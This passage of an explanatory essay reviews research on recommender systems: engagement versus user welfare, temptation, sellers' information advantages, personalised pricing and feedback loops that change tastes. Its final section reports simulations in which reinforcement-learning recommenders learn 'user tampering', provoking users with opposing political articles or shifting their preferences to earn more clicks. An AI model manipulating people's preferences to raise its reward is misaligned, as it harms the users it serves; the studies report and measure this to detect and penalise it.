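| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Engagement triples and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement always reduces the user's net gain to zero. This would explain why people who suddenly delete an app are often among its heaviest users. A user with foresight never does worse than by staying away, so "worse off" here means losing everything that a better feed would have provided.

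Moreish content can also be better content. If v̄ in this example is 3 + p instead of 3, the user does best when p is about 0.29, with a net gain of 4.17. Engagement keeps rising until p reaches about 0.85, where the net gain is again zero. Optimising for engagement therefore helps the user until p reaches about 0.29, but the company cannot tell from session lengths when p has passed that value.

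Kleinberg and colleagues also prove more generally that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than some other available content, then either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise without any impulsiveness. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold people who would have preferred one short video that answered their question. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's gain. So in this model, whether engagement is a reliable measure of the user's gain depends on the content.

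A company could collect other evidence to find out which kind of content it has. It could check whether people open the app less often as sessions get longer, or whether many leave when it suggests a break. If switching on automatic play increased the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip would probably be the more moreish. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, since any time beyond that corresponds to the second phase of the session. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which covers 1,445 sessions on social media and video apps, regret was more strongly correlated with the gap between the time people had intended to spend and the time they felt they had spent (0.48) than with the length of the session (0.20). People reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could have affected both answers.

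The model assumes that users can estimate their average gain accurately and that their tastes stay the same, although recommender systems may change tastes over time. Its proofs show that the problem can arise, but data are needed to determine how often it does.

### Temptation and the extra option

Economists studied self-control long before social media feeds existed. Robert Strotz, in 1955, and later David Laibson and others described people who give too much weight to the present and so abandon their own plans. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as having a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one, much as Kleinberg and colleagues do. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer instead treated temptation as a property of the options.

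Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, also give each item two properties. Enrichment is the value the user gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Their model concerns what people choose to watch rather than how long they stay. The user picks the option with the highest score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that temptation dominates. The options always include something off the platform. Here is an invented case in which λ is 0.25:

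| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something off the platform | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Prank clip | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user watches it and gets an enrichment of 8. If it adds the prank clip, the user watches that instead and gets 2. In this model, there is no limit to the harm that adding one sufficiently tempting item can do, whereas in standard theory an extra recommendation can do no harm because anyone can ignore it.

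Recommending only worthy things doesn't solve the problem. One of the three researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. In the table, a documentary with a temptation of 1 would score 2.75, and the user would leave to do the activity with an enrichment of 1.

The best recommendation depends on what the person would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues suggest that for someone about to gamble online, an entertaining science programme such as *MythBusters* is better than an informative video that the person would skip. For a student who should be revising, the best choice may be something dull enough that they go back to studying, or no recommendation at all.

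In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, a recommender that followed this principle produced more enrichment than recommenders that ranked by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Even though the model is designed around temptation, engagement optimisation (ranking by clicks) beat ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than the content on it, because it kept users away from those alternatives. However, the artificial users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and a further test used real film ratings but simulated clicks.

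A company can always choose not to send a proactive offer. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate software that recommends an outing only when it is likely enough that the enjoyment will at least cover the cost of getting there. In their simulations, ordinary recommendations made people better off on average than no recommendations, and selective ones made them better off still. That order held in 34 of the 35 variations they tried.

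### What Twitter users said they wanted

These models would matter little if people mostly engaged with what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users recruited through an online survey platform. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

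Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm therefore increased use while showing people political tweets that they were less likely to say they wanted.

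The researchers also built a third feed by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets according to their own answers and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement-ranked one, and readers felt happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. So one apparent fault of the engagement algorithm was that it showed people opponents they would rather not hear from.

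This third comparison was exploratory. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so the result is weak evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the political content users engage with differs from what they say they want, while for all other content taken together, the algorithm did no worse than a chronological list.

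*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the gap arises. The study asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose promoted posts very slightly matched their values in a replication.

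Likes and reposts matched people's values well. Replies matched them less well, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, presumably because people often reply to argue. Twitter's published formula weighted replies especially heavily, so a user who kept objecting to a certain kind of post could have been shown more of it. The study is correlational, and its records of individual likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 people, so this explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

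### Experiments that change the feed

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would be happier with a different feed, which asking them to rate posts cannot show. Their preregistered experiment randomly assigned 6,488 people to recommendations based on either their actual preferences or what they would ideally prefer. The second group clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and were more likely to say that their time had been well spent. This is the pattern the models predict, though the benefit is again self-reported rather than observed.

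Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. Participants found a news feed they had put together for an imaginary person more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. The researchers had screened out four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't show how common this gap is. Participants may also have preferred their own feed simply because they made it.

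Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a browser extension that let them describe what they wanted from YouTube Shorts. For some of them, the extension also asked occasional questions while they watched and adjusted the feed automatically. After ten days, 49 per cent of the videos in this group's feeds were of a kind they wanted, against 20 per cent for the others. People who got no prompts changed their settings an average of 0.14 times each, against 11.5 for those who did. If that holds more widely, a company cannot assume that users who leave their settings alone are content.

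Moving away from maximising engagement can reduce the time people spend on a platform, but it does not always do so. According to *Bonsai* (2025), Meta's experiments in 2020 with feeds closer to chronological order reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with several alternative rankings meant to reduce polarisation, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

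### Which self should a platform trust?

All of this assumes that people's considered preferences matter more than their clicks. *Recommended Selves* (2026) defends a version of this view in terms of second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Someone may click on a headline about what a 1990s star looks like now and still wish they didn't want to. Their behaviour reveals only the first preference, so on this view a recommender designed to respect both would have to ask users about the second.

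A sceptic can reply that the click was a choice too. Someone who watches silly videos after a hard day may know better how much rest they need than they did that morning, when they planned to read. Regret can be as unreliable as impulse, because people easily begrudge the hour once they are no longer tired. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers, which may predict behaviour badly. If someone leaves *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched for four months, that is also evidence of how much they want to see it. And in the Twitter audit, ranking posts by people's considered answers produced a more one-sided feed, so relying on reflection has drawbacks too.

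Anwar and colleagues answer that a platform cannot stay neutral, because ranking by clicks already favours the impulsive self. They suggest letting users choose at the outset between an engagement-based feed and one that aims at enrichment. In the two-selves version of the theory, they add, everyone would choose enrichment, because that feed serves the goals of the planning self, which is the one choosing. The proposal does not depend on a unanimous result, which would make the choice look biased. It requires only that people can choose when they are not in the middle of scrolling, and can switch if they find the enrichment feed joyless.

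Regret can be mistaken, but it can be compared with what the person wanted beforehand. Someone who planned to watch a serious film, gave up after twenty minutes and was glad to have done so probably made the wrong plan. But if someone meant to watch for ten minutes, stayed for two hours and later wished they hadn't, their plan and their later judgement both count against the extra viewing. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, participants who received what they ideally wanted were also, on average, more satisfied with how they had spent their time. That agreement is better evidence than regret alone, though someone who thinks all idleness is shameful might both plan against a lazy evening and feel guilty after one that did them good.

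## When does a seller's better information harm the buyer?

A seller can harm customers by knowing things they don't, such as which products will seem good for the first six months. Many economists expect such knowledge to help buyers, because it lets a seller match them with better products. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of when it helps buyers and when it doesn't. The paper uses "behavioural manipulation" for changes in behaviour that leave the user worse off, so in this section "manipulation" refers to a result as well as a method.

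### Products that look better than they are

In the model, a platform has several products, each either good (worth 1 to the buyer for as long as they use it) or bad (worth 0). At every moment the platform offers one product at a price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. At the start, neither side knows which products are good. The buyer learns about a product only by using it, and the only signal is bad news, which a bad product usually produces in time and a good product never produces.

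Some bad products are "glossy", which means that something hides their faults for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with polished graphics and often let them win early on. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), mentions credit cards and subscriptions whose benefits come first and whose costs come later. Three numbers describe gloss:

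- λ is the share of bad products that start out glossy.
- ρ is the rate at which gloss wears off, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.
- γ is the rate at which bad news arrives once the gloss has gone.

The buyer is no fool. They know that gloss exists and allow for it when judging a product that has given no trouble. If μ is the buyer's confidence that the product is good, then while no bad news arrives it grows at the rate:

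dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λₜ)γ

Here λₜ is the buyer's estimate of the probability that a bad product is still glossy. The higher λₜ is, the weaker the evidence from a trouble-free month that the product is good. The platform always charges μ, the full amount the product seems to be worth, so the price rises with the buyer's confidence. Buyers whose beliefs are right on average therefore break even.

Without data on similar customers, the platform knows no more than the buyer. It offers the product the buyer thinks most likely to be good, and switches to the next when bad news arrives. With that data, it can tell from the start which products are glossy for this buyer. The buyer doesn't realise this, and so infers nothing from which product the platform offers.

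Suppose the buyer gives each of two products a 50 per cent chance of being good, half of all bad products are glossy, and the platform can see that one of the two is glossy. The glossy product is certainly bad, while the other has a two-thirds chance of being good, since the platform knows it isn't glossy. If gloss lasts for years, the platform still does better to offer the bad product first. That product won't disappoint the buyer for a long time, and its price will climb, whereas the other has a one-in-three chance of disappointing the buyer. If gloss lasts only days, the bad product will soon lose its appeal, and the platform does better to offer the one that is probably good.

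Acemoglu and colleagues prove three results from this set-up. When gloss fades fast enough, the platform's extra knowledge makes buyers better off, because it steers them away from glossy products. When gloss lasts long enough, the same knowledge makes them worse off. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so higher profits after a company starts using customer data don't show which of the two has happened. (The proofs do not cover every speed in between.)

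The third result is that when gloss lasts, adding products makes buyers even worse off. The proof requires that the platform already has enough products and that buyers know little beforehand about which are good. With the proportions used above, any one product has a 25 per cent chance of being glossy. The chance that at least one is glossy is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten. If gloss never faded, the platform would need only one glossy product, since it could keep selling it for ever. An extra glossy product does harm because the platform chooses from the list before the buyer does, whereas the prank clip did harm by tempting the viewer.

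### A simplified example

The following example leaves out the buyer's learning and keeps only the platform's choice. The platform counts income in the next period as worth 0.9 of income now. A sound product earns it 1 per period for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A glossy product earns 1.5 per period until the gloss wears off and the customer leaves. If that happens with probability q at the end of each period, the glossy product is worth:

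1.5 / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

| Chance that gloss wears off, per period | Average periods before it does | Worth of glossy product to platform | Worth of sound product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10.3 | 10 |

Deception is profitable only in the second row. It breaks even at a probability of about 0.056, or 18 periods on average. If customers pay the full 1.5 each time for a glossy product that is worth nothing to them, the average customer loses 3 in the first row and 30 in the second. The seller therefore has a reason to deceive only in the case where the customer loses more.

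The deceiver loses more in the example than in the full model. In the model, a disappointed buyer moves on to the next product on the same platform, so the platform loses a sale but keeps the customer.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that buyers don't know what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fully rational buyers could treat any offer as a trick unless it was the product they already rated highest. The platform could then make no use of its data. This would protect buyers from manipulation, but they would lose the benefit they get when gloss fades fast. That benefit also depends on their ignorance, because they pay what an average product seems to be worth and get a better one. If buyers knew how good the platform's advice was, the platform could charge for it.

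The results still hold if the platform makes some mistakes about gloss, or if good products are sometimes glossy too, as long as bad ones are glossy more often. But they depend on buyers being slow to find out what they have bought, so the model applies better to a food supplement or a savings product than to a jacket, where the buyer soon knows whether it fits.

The model has only one platform, and the 2023 version lists competition as an open question, along with whether users would eventually notice the manipulation. It also calls for data on how common this kind of manipulation is. Many people already suspect that apps know a lot about them, which is some reason to think the bias will shrink, but a buyer with only a general suspicion still doesn't know which offers to refuse.

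### Biased advice to buyers who know it is biased

Buyers can get bad recommendations even when they understand exactly how the seller makes them. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows this for a seller that knows which customers a new product suits but has to charge everyone the same price. The following invented example uses a simplified version of the model, without its second sales channel.

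A shop pays £75 a pair for a running shoe. Of its 100 potential customers, 40 are easy to please and would value the shoe at £90. The other 60 are particular. The shoe would be worth £110 to half of them and £30 to the other half, but only the shop's software can tell who is in which half.

| What the shop does | Price | Pairs sold | Shop's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends honestly, high price | £110 | 30 | £1,050 | £0 |
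| Recommends honestly, lower price | £90 | 70 | £1,050 | £600 |
| Also recommends to 10 customers it doesn't suit | £90 | 80 | £1,200 | £0 |

In the last row, a customer who gets a recommendation knows that it is right three times in four. The shoe is then worth (3 × £110 + £30)/4 = £90 on average, so customers who buy it at £90 break even on average. Thirty of them gain £20 each, and ten lose £60 each. Honest advice at £90 would leave £600 with the customers the shoe suits. The shop prefers to make a few bad recommendations because they turn part of that money into profit. The rest is wasted because the shoes cost £75 to supply and are worth only £30 to the customers they don't suit.

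Forcing the shop to be honest might not help. If it then charged £90, the shop and buyers together would gain £1,650 instead of £1,200. If it charged £110, the 40 easy-going customers would not buy, and the total would fall to £1,050. The shop earns the same at either price, so a small change in the mix of customers would decide which one it charged. Peitz and Sobolev find that a rule requiring fully honest recommendations can also help or do harm in their full model, including when a marketplace makes the recommendation and a separate seller sets the price.

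If the shop could charge each customer a different price, it would give honest advice even without a rule requiring it. It would sell to the same 70 people and keep the whole £1,650. The recommendations would be perfect, but buyers would gain nothing from them because each would pay exactly what the shoe was worth to them, either £110 or £90.

### What the best slots on the screen are worth

Online sellers can also steer customers by choosing what to put first. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, measured this effect in an experiment with a telecommunications company that rents out films through customers' televisions. For six months, a new menu called "Good Deals" showed each of more than 600,000 households 15 films, drawn at random from that month's set of 45 popular titles and arranged in random order. The company also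 randomly assigned households to normal prices or reduced ones, which were 25 per cent lower on average. This randomisation let the researchers separate the effects of position and price from the quality of the film.

People in that country read from left to right, and customers were less sensitive to price when a film was on the left. For subscribers to the company's premium service, a 10 per cent higher price meant about 3.0 per cent fewer rentals in most positions on the menu, but only 2.3 per cent fewer in the first two. The effect came from popular, recent or highly rated films. Putting an obscure film first did not make people more willing to pay for it.

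This gives the company a reason to put the films that earn it the most from customers' inattention to price in the best places, even if other films would be better value for customers. Zhang and colleagues used the estimates to simulate different orderings of 1,000 random sets of 15 films. When the company ordered films to maximise profit, consumer surplus was 8.4 per cent lower on average than under the ordering that was best for customers, and 28.7 per cent lower in the worst case. Using the best ordering for customers would have reduced the company's profit by 7.2 per cent. Under the profit-maximising ordering, the combined surplus of company and customers was only about 2 per cent below its maximum, so most of what customers lost went to the company.

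The ordering that is best for customers is a demanding standard, however, because no shop offers it. The profit-maximising order gave customers about as much surplus as lists of the bestselling, most-rated or highest-rated films, which many companies use.

The figures are also less certain than the experiment's size suggests. The 600,000 households rented only 2,238 films from the menu, and none of them received the profit-maximising order. Consumer surplus depends on how many people would still rent at much higher prices, which the experiment didn't test. The simulated software distinguished only between standard and premium subscribers. A system that knew each household's habits might exploit them more, or might match films to them so much better that they gained overall.

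Evidence from shops that do personalise their rankings is more favourable. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) found that a large online retailer gave some weight to profit in its rankings, but its customers still gained. However, *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that when a marketplace puts each customer's best matches first, sellers' pricing software may settle on higher prices, because a price cut then wins fewer customers.

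### Who pays more when prices are personal?

Personalised pricing uses the seller's information most directly. Dubé and Misra studied it in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022) at ZipRecruiter, an American website where employers advertise jobs. The buyers were businesses, mostly small ones in the part of the study with personalised prices, so the results may not carry over to households.

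The company first quoted new customers random monthly prices. Dubé and Misra used the responses, and the details customers had given when registering, to estimate what each would pay. The company had been charging $99, but the most profitable single price was $327. Compared with that price, personal prices would raise profit by 19 per cent and reduce the buyers' total surplus by 25 per cent. Yet 63 per cent of buyers would pay less. The minority willing to pay most, who tended to be larger firms, would lose more than the other buyers gained. Someone who cares more about small firms than large ones could reasonably prefer the personal prices.

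A second experiment tested personal prices, capped at $499, on new customers. Revenue per potential customer was $41.59 with personal prices, against $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $22.57 at $99. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, though it is close to the difference predicted from the first experiment.

How much buyers lose depends on which single price is used for comparison. With the cap, their surplus was 2 per cent lower than at $327, but 11 per cent lower than at $249, the single price the company chose. Dubé and Misra estimated in a 2017 working paper that uncapped personal prices reduced buyers' surplus by 47 per cent compared with the original $99. About two-thirds of that loss came from the company learning that it could charge everybody more, which requires an experiment but no personal data.

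Dubé and Misra also simulated what would happen if the company could use only some of its data. Buyers did worse under every version than with the best single price, and under some versions they did worse than with full personalisation. Taking away one kind of data can remove the discounts and leave the surcharges, so a partial ban on using data may hurt the people it is meant to protect.

### When does reputation protect the buyer?

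The usual reply is that cheating customers is bad for business. ZipRecruiter capped its prices partly because managers feared that very high ones would create ill will. Morozov and colleagues argue that online retailers have reason to put customers first because they grow by keeping them. In the film experiment, customers' inattention to the prices of films in the best positions appeared mainly in the first four months and then faded. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as customers learning not to trust a film's position, though customers may just have got used to a new menu.

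As with Offer B, reputation protects customers only if they notice that they did badly, can buy elsewhere and expect to buy again. In the simplified example, if half of all customers leave each period whatever they are sold, the platform counts the next period at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The sound product is then worth only 2 to the platform, the same as a glossy product whose gloss has a 50 per cent chance of wearing off each period. At 0.9, that glossy product was worth only about a quarter as much as the sound one. A seller of cars or houses is in a similar position, since few of its customers will be back soon.

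Buyers often struggle to find out that a seller has used its information against them. A customer who rents a fairly good film can't know that the company put a better one further along the row without looking through the rest. If the two films were almost equally good, the customer has lost little, but the company can do this indefinitely. Some customers may know that the first film isn't the best one and take it anyway, because searching is a nuisance. Personalised prices are also hard to check. ZipRecruiter didn't publish its prices, and a firm had to register before it could see one, so most customers would never have learned that others paid less.

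Knowing about the bias doesn't always help either. The shop in the invented case had no reputation for honesty to lose, and the runners knew that one recommendation in four was wrong. They bought the shoes anyway because the price made it a fair bet.

Each new customer also has to learn a seller's reputation for themselves, unless disappointed customers warn them. A fast-growing company can lose the trust of its older customers and still have plenty of others it hasn't yet let down.

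## Can a recommender change what people want?

A music service that knows a listener dislikes jazz can leave it out, or play a little every week until the listener comes to like it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling doesn't cover the second possibility because it assumes that people's tastes stay the same. If tastes can change, a company may earn more by changing what its customers like than by learning what they already like.

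### How the loop works

Recommendations and tastes can affect each other in a loop:

1. The software shows an item that it predicts the person will respond to.
2. The person responds, and may also change a little. They might get used to a genre, follow a new account, or become annoyed and visit less often.
3. The company records the response and trains the next version of the software on it.
4. The new version shows more of whatever got a response, to a person who is no longer quite the same.

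A recommender can change what people want even if it optimises only the next click, but choosing an item for its effect on a person's tastes doesn't make that click more likely. Doing so can increase the recommender's total reward if the company trains it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises reward over many steps. Meta and YouTube have both worked on recommenders of this kind.

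Suppose a news app will show someone 30 articles. She clicks on 40 per cent of articles from her own political side and 10 per cent of those from the other side. Seeing eight articles from the other side would annoy her so much that she would then click on 70 per cent of articles from her own.

| Plan | Clicks on first 8 articles | Clicks on next 8 | Clicks on last 14 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
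| Own side throughout | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Other side first, then own side | 0.8 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 16.2 |

The two plans have produced the same expected number of clicks after 16 articles. Software that counts only the next click always shows her own side, because a 40 per cent chance of a click is better than 10 per cent, but software that counts clicks over all 30 articles gets more by provoking her first. People whose clicks are easy to predict are also valuable, because the software wastes fewer recommendations on them.

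Counting fewer future steps is only a partial remedy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but makes people trust later recommendations less. A recommender can register that loss only if it counts later clicks, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A short horizon also rules out useful influence that takes time, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

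### What happens with simulated users

Software can also behave as if it planned ahead when its makers have designed it not to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a simple game in which co-operating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. Software trained only on its present reward should never co-operate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often learned to co-operate, because copies that had recently co-operated were receiving the extra point when the replacements were made.

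Another experiment repeated the comparison with a simulated news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selecting the most accurate copies of the software improved predictions sooner, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. Some of the improvement can therefore come from losing users whose behaviour the software predicts badly. Moving copies between separate groups of users, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

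Companies also select among versions of a recommender when they run A/B tests and keep the winner. A test that lasts for months and counts return visits may favour a version that changes what its users want, even though engineers trained each version only to predict the next click.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a case much like the news app above. For each simulated user, their software chose 30 articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, since in this simulation nothing it showed them would shift their views.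 It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". Their test is whether the software recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. A much cruder program that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many clicks. So a company might lose few clicks by avoiding tampering, but its software may learn to tamper even when the gain is small.

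*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes before a company releases a new recommender. Engineers train a model on people's past choices to learn how their preferences change, then use it to simulate how the new recommender would affect those preferences. They can then train the recommender to choose items that people would also have valued under their initial preferences, and under the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the average total value of the chosen items over 1,000 simulated runs.

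| Recommender | Judged by current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its choices had slightly negative value under people's original preferences. The recommender that optimised the next choice moved people in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below the level of the next-choice recommender. The penalised recommender scores well in the last two columns partly because the researchers trained it on those measures.

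All three studies used simulated users designed to be changeable. Krueger and colleagues made users' interest grow with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarise users, citing experiments on social media users, and Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences more predictable. The simulations show that training can produce a recommender that benefits from changing people if there is a way to do so, but they can't show how easily real people change.

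### Tests on real people

A field experiment on a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users follows the loop most closely. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the app ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. About 18 per cent of this group received one of the videos, against 2 per cent of the others. In the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

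Luo and colleagues conclude that some people already had a taste for celebrity content, which the software had been showing them too little of, and that it detected this from their response to the reminders and adjusted their feeds. The random assignment shows that the campaign, which was meant to help people sleep but kept them up later, caused the rise in use. The rise doesn't show whether the taste was new, because a new taste would also raise use. An existing taste is still the more plausible explanation for how the change began, because a single clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to give anyone a lasting new interest. The weeks of celebrity videos that followed might have strengthened that taste.

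Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the algorithm changed some users' political opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. They were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties didn't measurably change.

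Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow the accounts they had found through the algorithm. If so, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss a change that happened years earlier. However, the two comparisons involve different people, and the 24 per cent who had been using the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for other reasons.

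Other evidence suggests that changing a feed doesn't always change people's tastes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that reduced the toxic content shown to users who had been most drawn to it. They shared fewer toxic posts in total but a larger proportion of the ones they saw, so their appetite for such content apparently persisted, at least during the experiment. They also shared fewer posts of all kinds, and a survey suggested that they spent more time on other apps.

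Feeds can therefore change what real people watch, whom they follow and some of what they think. None of these experiments tested for the risk suggested by the simulations, that software could learn to change people *because* this would make them more profitable later.

### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies shape behaviour because this is the surest way to predict it. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for signs of this motive in public data. Rystrøm reasoned that if Amazon had shaped behaviour in this way, it should have become harder over time for people to change their taste in books.

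What the paper's subtitle calls "coerciveness" is a measure named Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury devised in 2019. Each reader has a preference score for each category of book, such as thrillers:

Preference score = Σ (rating × how well the book fits the category)

The reader's normal range is the average of their recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. A preference counts as changed when the scores move from above this range to below it, and Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller scores go from unusually high to unusually low by way of 4, 3 and 3, the barrier is 10. If the only score in between is a 4, the barrier is 4. The higher barrier is meant to reflect that the first reader had to do more to show the system that their taste had changed.

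The data held about 51 million ratings by 15 million people from 1998 to 2018. After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the period. The estimate comes from about 50,000 people, roughly one in 300, because the measure works only for readers who rate many books and whose scores fall in this way. It therefore leaves out people who never managed to change, whom a coercive system would have affected most.

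A larger problem is establishing whether Amazon's recommendations caused the rise in barriers, because the data don't include what Amazon recommended, what people looked at or what they bought without rating. Barriers would also have risen if readers had begun to lose interest in a genre more gradually, for reasons unconnected with Amazon. An earlier study of the film site MovieLens, which Rystrøm cites, shows that without a comparison group, a recommender can seem to cause a change that it didn't. The range of films seen by users who followed the site's recommendations narrowed slightly over time, but it narrowed more for users who didn't follow them.

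Rystrøm accepts that the study is no "smoking gun". A public audit like this can show that heavy raters' behaviour has changed, which may justify asking the company for its records. To conclude that a recommender changed people's preferences, an auditor would also need to know what the recommender showed them and what similar people did without it. Researchers can use fake accounts to find out what a system recommends, but not how those recommendations affect real people's preferences.

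### Which preferences should count?

Even if an auditor had all this and could prove that a recommender had changed someone's tastes, that alone would not show that it had done anything wrong. People find favourite authors and new hobbies through recommendations, and a rule against all change would stop a music service from playing anything unfamiliar. Krueger and colleagues distinguish software that is not rewarded for changing people's preferences from software that acts to keep them fixed. The first is usually better, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

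To tell good changes from bad ones, we need to decide which of a person's preferences to judge by. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues show how hard this is with an imaginary user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theory videos. If the software shows him one, he counts it as a loss of 100, but it turns him into a believer, and he counts each later one as a gain of 100. Over three or more videos, software that maximises the total of his reactions at the time will convert him. The table shows the result under each of five possible benchmarks.

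| Preferences that count | Convert Bob? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | No | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those he has at each moment | Yes, over three or more videos | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Yes | Excuses any change that wins him over |
| Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives no credit for improving on them, and nobody can observe them |
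| All of these, each of which must favour having the system over not having it | No | May permit nothing at all |

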